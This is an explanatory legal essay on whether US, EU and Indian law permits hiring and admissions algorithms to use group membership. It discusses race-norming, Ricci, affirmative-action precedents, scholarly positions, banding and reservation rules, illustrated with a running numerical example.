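| All | 33/80 = 41.3% | 7/20 = 35% | 6.3 points |

The court can use both results from the measure to decide whether experience is a legitimate reason for the gap. This suits a legal system in which justification depends on the case. But somebody has to choose which factor to consider, and a gap in experience may itself reflect earlier discrimination.

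Comparing shares also reveals exclusion that subtracting selection rates can obscure. In the pool of 600 people from A and 400 from B where all 20 places went to A, the selection rates differed by only 3.3 percentage points. But B made up 40.8% of the people rejected and none of those selected, a disparity of 40.8 percentage points.

The problem returns for a very small group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants come from a minority and none of them gets one of 2,000 places, although equal rates would give the group 20. Its share of those rejected is 1.25%, so the disparity is only 1.25 points. The impact ratio is zero, and a judge would need to see that ratio or the counts to recognise that the employer had rejected the whole group.

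## Whether the law allows a ranking to consider group membership

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, a network of public offices that refers job seekers to employers, compared people only with members of their own racial group. Its General Aptitude Test Battery was the most widely used employment test in the country by the end of the decade, and one analysis suggested that it could help select people for all 12,000 jobs in the US economy. Referring people by raw score would have produced large racial gaps, so the Department of Labor converted each score into a percentile within the test-taker's racial group. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) gives an example in which a raw score of 300 could put a white test-taker at the 45th percentile and a Black test-taker at the 83rd.

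Critics called this race-norming. With a fixed number of places, it produces demographic parity. If the employer in the running example hires everyone in the top fifth of their own group, it hires 12 people from A and 8 from B.

Congress banned the practice in 1991. President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a civil rights bill the year before because he feared it would lead employers to hire by quota. The compromise that followed amended Title VII to bar employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cut-offs for them or otherwise altering their results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even to an affirmative action plan that would otherwise be lawful.

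### Whether a ranking score is a test

A written exam is clearly a test. A federal appeals court held that the city of Shreveport broke the ban when it separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. Another appeals court said that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would also break it. The ban applies even when an adjustment would make the score more accurate. Bent imagines a city whose written exam predicts success only for white firefighters and whose field test predicts it only for other firefighters. The city could not weight the two parts 75–25 for one group and 25–75 for the other. Courts do allow some differences in physical tests, such as requiring 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women.

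It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that scores résumés. Bent thinks it does not, because Congress wrote "employment practice" elsewhere in Title VII but used the narrower phrase here, and the debates of 1991 were about ability tests like the Employment Service's. On this reading, the ban would not stop an employer with a valid affirmative action plan from interviewing white applicants with a school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), agrees that a model may fall outside the ban if it relies on past records instead of answers to set tasks. Ho and Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), are more doubtful. They think the separate cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues use for equal opportunity resemble race-norming.

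Bent's reading fits the text, but it makes legality depend on where the score came from. A 12–8 split would be unlawful if the employer ranked applicants by a coding exercise, but might be lawful if it ranked them by résumé. Many commercial scores combine both kinds of information.

Re-ranking probably doesn't avoid the ban if the underlying score is a test result. LinkedIn's algorithm changes the order but not the scores. But the equal-opportunity list of 15 from A and 5 from B excludes A's 16th applicant, who scored 81, and includes B's fifth, who scored 77, just as a lower cut-off for B would have done.

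Even outside the ban, an employer is subject to Title VII's general rule against disparate treatment. Bent thinks any constraint that uses race breaks this rule unless the employer can justify it, because a person chose to put race into the program. A rejected applicant could also prove the effect easily by running the program again without the constraint. In the running example, this would identify the two people from A who were rejected because of the equal opportunity constraint, or the five who were rejected because of the parity constraint.

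### Ricci v. DeStefano

The leading case on changing a selection because of its racial results began in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003 the city held written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain in its fire department. Many candidates studied for months at their own expense. The firm that designed the exams interviewed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters about the work and put two minority assessors on each three-person oral panel. White candidates still passed at much higher rates:

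| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

City rules required each vacancy to go to one of the three highest remaining scorers. There were eight vacancies for lieutenant and seven for captain, so only the top ten lieutenant candidates and the top nine captain candidates could be promoted immediately. All ten lieutenant candidates were white, as were seven of the captain candidates, and the other two were Hispanic. The city's civil service board split two to two on whether to accept the results, so the city made no promotions from them. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

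In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters who had sued New Haven. It held that the city had rejected the results of its promotion exams because of race, however good its intentions. That was lawful only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The pass rates failed the four-fifths rule, but the city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the jobs or it had turned down an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The Court found no strong evidence of either.

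The same reasoning would make it hard for the employer in the running example to discard its list of 17 and 3. The impact ratio is low, at 0.26, but all 20 people on the list are qualified, so the employer would probably win a disparate impact case and has no strong basis for fearing one. Bent expects most hiring algorithms to raise this problem. An algorithm trained to predict good performance is arguably job-related by design, and a constraint that makes it less accurate may not count as an equally valid alternative. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would make selection methods easier to defend, so even fewer employers would have a strong basis for changing their results.

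Employers have more freedom before they select anyone. The Court said they may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity while they are designing a test. New Haven gave the written part 60% of the marks and the oral part 40%. Bent thinks the city could have chosen weights of 30% and 70% for everyone if it had found in advance that they were equally valid and less likely to cause a disparity. Kim adds that *Ricci* rested partly on the expectations of people who had studied for an announced exam. Applicants who submit a résumé rarely have such expectations about the model that will score it, so an employer can usually change the model for the next round.

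### Voluntary affirmative action

Two older cases let employers take race or sex into account to correct an imbalance in their workforce. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser Aluminum and a union had set up a training programme for skilled craft jobs at a plant in Louisiana. Black people made up 39% of the local workforce but held only five of the plant's 273 craft jobs. Kaiser ranked applicants by seniority, with a representation constraint that reserved at least half the places for Black workers until their share of craft jobs approached their share of the local workforce. The first group had seven Black trainees and six white ones. Brian Weber, a rejected white applicant, had more seniority than any of the seven Black trainees, but the Supreme Court upheld the plan.

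*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) concerned a county agency in California where women held none of the 238 skilled craft jobs. Paul Johnson scored 75 in an interview for a road dispatcher job, and Diane Joyce scored 73. The agency considered sex as one factor and chose Joyce. The Court upheld this decision too.

As Bent summarises the two cases, a plan is valid under three conditions:

- It responds to a "manifest imbalance" in a type of job that has traditionally excluded the group.
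- It does not "unnecessarily trammel" the rights of other workers or bar them from advancing.
- It is temporary, if it sets aside a specific number of places.

A post on the labour law blog OnLabor gives a fuller list by the law professors George Rutherglen and Daniel Ortiz, which also requires a plan to be flexible and reasonably related to the relevant labour market. The post adds that a general wish for a more diverse workforce is not enough.

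These conditions match neither fairness criterion, because they concern the employer's existing staff, whereas demographic parity and equal opportunity concern the applicants for a particular set of places. If B is already well represented on the staff, the employer has no ground for a plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*, even with a list of 17 and 3.

The target also depends on whether the job requires special training. *Johnson* said that when it does, the right comparison is with people who have that training. If B makes up 40% of local workers but 25% of those with the training, an employer with an imbalance could aim for B to fill about five of the 20 places, the same number as under equal opportunity in the running example. Kaiser could use the general workforce as its comparison because it was choosing people to train.

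These cases differ from *Ricci* mainly in timing. One federal appeals court treats a procedure that an employer sets up in advance for a whole group as affirmative action, under *Weber* and *Johnson*. If the employer throws out the results of an established procedure because of their racial make-up, *Ricci* applies. A minimum for B is therefore easier to defend if it is written into the program before anyone applies than if it is imposed on a finished list.

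### What the 2023 Harvard ruling decided

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority held that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. It also found that the programmes relied on stereotypes, had no clear end point and counted race against some applicants, because places were limited and an advantage for some was a disadvantage for others. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, but it must judge the applicant's individual qualities, not their race.

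The ruling applied Title VI, which covers institutions that receive federal money, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It did not interpret Title VII or overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, so it did not decide whether a private employer may adopt an affirmative action plan.

It did make such plans look less secure. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Title VI and Title VII use almost the same words to ban discrimination. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held unanimously that members of a majority group need no more evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination under Title VII. Public employers face more legal risk than private ones because they must satisfy the equal protection guarantee as well as Title VII.

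The federal government has also changed what it asks of employers. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) describes the conflicting pressures that companies already faced around 2020. The Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors questioned whether Microsoft's plan to double its number of Black managers and senior staff was discriminatory. At about the same time, the office announced a settlement in which Microsoft agreed to $3 million in back pay and interest over hiring disparities that affected Asian applicants. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 order that had required federal contractors to practise affirmative action.

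### Four views of group-aware algorithms

Legal scholars disagree about which uses of group membership count as discrimination and what could justify them. The main contributions date from 2020 to 2022, before the Harvard ruling.

Bent would allow a wide range of constraints, including demographic parity, as affirmative action. An employer that sets a constraint before hiring anyone is acting in advance, as Kaiser did. Not every employer can show an imbalance in its existing workforce, so Bent would also let an employer act if it could show that the algorithm would probably produce a disparity large enough to start a disparate impact claim, whether or not the employer had a good defence. Under that test, the employer in the running example could adopt a minimum for B before the next round of hiring. Courts would have to loosen *Weber* and *Johnson* to accept the proposal, and since 2023 the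 Supreme Court has moved in the other direction.

Kim thinks this analysis begins in the wrong place, because many ways of taking race into account need no special justification. If supervisors give Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, an employer that removes those ratings has considered race, but it has not discriminated against white applicants, who had no right to an unfair advantage. Kim says the same of choosing a better label, and gives the care-programme algorithm as an example. By contrast, selecting a fixed percentage of the top scorers in each racial group is probably unlawful, because it resembles a quota. Kim considers the law uncertain on programs that automatically remove information correlated with race until the gap disappears. Kim thinks these programs are easier to defend if the designer can explain why each piece of information was unreliable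 or unfair.

Kim also questions Bent's test of running the program again without the constraint. Designers choose among many possible models, and one study found that removing a single person from the training data could change the result for someone else. A rejected applicant therefore cannot point to one correct model that would have hired them. This reply is good when the employer considers race while building the model, but poor for re-ranking, because the program first produces a group-blind order and then changes it, so anyone can compare the two lists.

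*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) is mainly about constitutional law and the risk scores that courts use for defendants. Separate cut-offs for Black and white people would face strict scrutiny, under which a government must show that a racial classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Hellman thinks such cut-offs would probably fail this test. But an algorithm might lawfully use race to decide which other facts to consider. If unstable housing predicted reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, the algorithm could count it only for white defendants, so that everyone's prediction was based on relevant facts.

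Hellman supports this with two uses of race that courts have allowed without strict scrutiny: the census question about race, and a police search for a suspect whom a victim has described by race. The police are relying on a description of one person rather than a generalisation about a racial group.

Hellman's proposal faces a legal difficulty because "housing predicts less for Black defendants" is a generalisation about a racial group. Ho and Xiang cite sex discrimination cases in which the Supreme Court rejected rules based on accurate statistics. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), it rejected a higher drinking age for men although police had arrested 2% of young men and only 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. It also refused to let a pension plan charge women more because they live longer on average. Courts usually review racial classifications more strictly than those based on sex, so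 these cases weigh against Hellman's proposal, though none of them involved an algorithm that used group membership to interpret other facts. In hiring, the 1991 ban would also prohibit applying the method to test scores.

Using group membership more accurately does not always help the disadvantaged group either. In the earlier example where scores were noisier for group B, adjusting for the noise cut B's places from ten to six.

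Ho and Xiang look for a justification in the law on government contracts. The Supreme Court rejected the University of Michigan's practice of giving minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale, but courts have allowed governments to favour minority contractors by explicit amounts. A city that accepts somewhat higher bids from minority-owned firms, for example, must have strong evidence that it played a part in discrimination, and the preference must fit that evidence. Cities' studies usually compare the share of contracts that minority-owned firms win with their share of the qualified firms. This comparison resembles Thorndike's rule. Courts have often rejected these studies because they did not separate qualified firms from unqualified ones.

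This approach would limit the size of a constraint on a ranking. Suppose a public employer's score includes ratings from its own managers, and records show that biased ratings have lowered the score of every applicant from B by five points. Correcting the error would change the list from 17 and 3 to 15 and 5, as in the earlier example of a test that understated B's scores. The evidence would support those two extra places for B but not the three more that demographic parity requires.

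The approach has the advantage of tying the constraint to a measured cause, but Ho and Xiang admit that it may protect minorities too little. An employer usually cannot correct for unequal schools or for discrimination in society at large, because it did not cause them. A new agency has no record of discrimination to remedy, even if it can see that its algorithm will produce a disparity. However, the Harvard ruling weakened this justification less than it weakened the diversity justification. The few purposes that the Court said can justify a government's use of race still include remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law.

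The four positions compare as follows:

| Method | Bent | Kim | Hellman | Ho and Xiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a better label or data for everyone | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Use group membership to interpret other facts | Needs a valid affirmative action plan | Often lawful | Possibly lawful | Needs evidence of the body's own discrimination |
| Separate cut-offs or reserved places | Needs a valid plan, and not for test scores | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Needs such evidence, and the size must match it |

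All four would accept a better label, which also substantially reduced the racial gap in the care programme. They differ on the methods that can guarantee a particular number of places.

### Bands of similar scores

Some selectors try to change the result without looking at anyone's group. Salem and colleagues recommend banding, which treats scores as tied when the difference between them is too small to mean much. Suppose two places are left and a band from 77 to 81 contains only A's 16th and 17th applicants and B's fourth and fifth. A lottery among the four would give each group one place on average, for a final list of 16 from A and 4 from B.

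In the Chicago firefighters case, the appeals court accepted banding as an ordinary way to remove meaningless distinctions, but warned that a city could not use it to disguise race-norming. The width of the band should therefore depend on the measurement error, not on how many places the employer wants B to have.

### Montgomery County's magnet schools

A case before the Supreme Court will help decide how easily people can challenge a neutral rule that a selector may have chosen for its effect on groups. The case concerns four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. A 2016 report found large racial and economic disparities in the county's advanced programmes (Mark and Orellana Hernandez, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case challenging admissions criteria*). The school district then changed its admissions rules, and the share of places going to Asian American students fell.

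The district adopted its present rule during the pandemic. According to *The Supreme Court Just Took a Magnet School Admissions Case* (Florence, 2026), it began to consider every fifth grader instead of only those whose parents applied, and stopped using teacher recommendations. Students who meet thresholds for grades, reading level and test scores enter a lottery. The district compares each student with others at the same school, so a student at a richer school needs a higher test score to qualify. Asian American students are concentrated in those richer schools.

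A group of mostly Asian American parents says the district designed the rule to admit fewer Asian American students. The district calls the rule a "colorblind lottery". ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) explains that two lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students' share of the places was still at least as large as their share of the applicants. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the parents must show this kind of disproportionate harm before a court will consider their other evidence of intentional discrimination.

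The choice of benchmark can settle such a case. Suppose the employer in the running example replaces its score with a new rule, and the list changes from 17 and 3 to 13 and 7:

| Benchmark for group A | A's share before | A's share now | Harm to A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of applicants | 60% | 65% of places | No |
| A's share under the old rule | 85% | 65% of places | Yes |

The parents argue that the first benchmark lets a government set racial targets, meet them and escape any inquiry into its intent. They are right, because an official could write in an email that A has too many places, pick a rule that cuts its share to exactly 60%, and face no claim. The benchmark also does not account for qualifications. If A makes up more than 60% of the qualified applicants, its members can have a lower chance of a place than equally qualified applicants from B, even while A holds more than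 60% of the places.

But the second benchmark implies that A is entitled to the old rule. If the old score was biased in A's favour, any correction would count as harm to A. The appeals court relied on its earlier decision about a selective high school in Virginia, where Asian American students were about 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers under a new policy. Their share of offers had been much higher before, but the court refused to use that earlier share as the standard.

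The parents' better argument is that plaintiffs should not have to meet either benchmark to bring a claim. A gap is evidence of intent, like a revealing email, and a court could weigh the two together. Dropping the benchmarks as a condition would not make every attempt to broaden access unlawful. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a plaintiff would still have to show that a government adopted a neutral rule because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

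Florence expects argument in early 2027, and a ruling for the parents would only revive their lawsuit. The case still matters for ranking methods that avoid group labels during selection. The program described earlier, which searches for new weights on grades and test scores, takes its minimums for women and Black students as inputs. The final formula is neutral, but the code records the group targets used to produce it. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the decision could also affect the role of disparate impact in employment cases.

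### Preference between equal candidates in the European Union

EU law gives employers more room than US law to favour an under-represented sex, but mostly when candidates are equally qualified. The European Court of Justice drew the limits in three cases:

| Case | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | The German state of Bremen gave automatic priority to equally qualified women where they were under-represented | Unlawful |
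| *Marschall* (1997) | North Rhine-Westphalia gave similar priority, unless reasons specific to a man tipped the balance | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Sweden let universities appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man, unless the difference was very large | Unlawful |

An employer may therefore use sex to break a tie, provided that it also considers each candidate's individual circumstances. A re-ranking program that always moves up the next woman when the list has fewer women than a set minimum meets neither condition, because it may pass over a better-qualified man and nobody considers his individual circumstances.

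The effect of tie-breaking depends on what "equally qualified" means. If all 40 people in the running example who can do the job count as equally qualified, tie-breaking could justify a list of 12 and 8. If a one-point difference makes one person better qualified, ties are rare and tie-breaking changes almost nothing. Banding falls between these extremes.

Directive 2022/2381 applies the same approach to the boards of large listed companies. It set a target for the under-represented sex to hold at least 40% of non-executive seats, or 33% of all directors' seats, by June 2026. A company that falls short must compare candidates by clear and neutral criteria fixed in advance. If two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the under-represented sex unless weightier legal reasons favour the other. The directive requires a preference that *Marschall* only permitted, but it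 does not require a company to appoint a less qualified candidate.

### Reserved places in India

India's constitution expressly allows the state to reserve places in public jobs and education. In national recruitment by open competition, 15% of posts are reserved for Scheduled Castes (the groups once treated as untouchable), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, and 27% for Other Backward Classes (socially and educationally disadvantaged communities). Since 2019, a further 10% have been reserved for poorer people outside these groups.

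The number of reserved places does not by itself determine how many people from a group get in. Suppose the employer reserves five of its 20 places for B, and two of B's applicants are among the 15 highest scorers overall:

| Order of filling | Open places (15) | Reserved places (5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open places first | 13 from A, 2 from B | 5 from B | 13 from A, 7 from B |
| Reserved places first | 15 from A | 5 from B | 15 from A, 5 from B |

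If the employer fills the open places first, B's two highest scorers win open places, and the five reserved places go to the next five applicants from B. If it fills the reserved places first, B's top five applicants take them, and nobody else from B scores high enough for an open place. B gets seven places under the first procedure and five under the second, although both reserve the same number of places and use the same scores.

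India uses the first method for caste and tribe, so a member of a reserved group who earns an open place does not count against the group's quota. Reservations for women and people with disabilities usually work as minimums within each category. The selector counts the group's members who got in by score and adds more only if there are too few. For the employer, a minimum of five for B would give 15 and 5, the same as filling the reserved places first.

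Indian courts have also addressed differences within groups. Better-off members of the Other Backward Classes, whom the courts call the "creamy layer", cannot use the reservation. This prevents a privileged person from gaining an advantage because their group is disadvantaged on average. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed states to divide the Scheduled Castes into smaller groups and reserve places for the most disadvantaged castes among them.

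Overlapping reservations caused a further problem when Uttar Pradesh recruited police constables. The state had set aside some of the open places for women but refused to consider women from reserved groups for them, even though some had scored higher than the women it selected. In *Saurav Yadav* (2020), the Supreme Court held that open places are open to everyone, including women from reserved groups.
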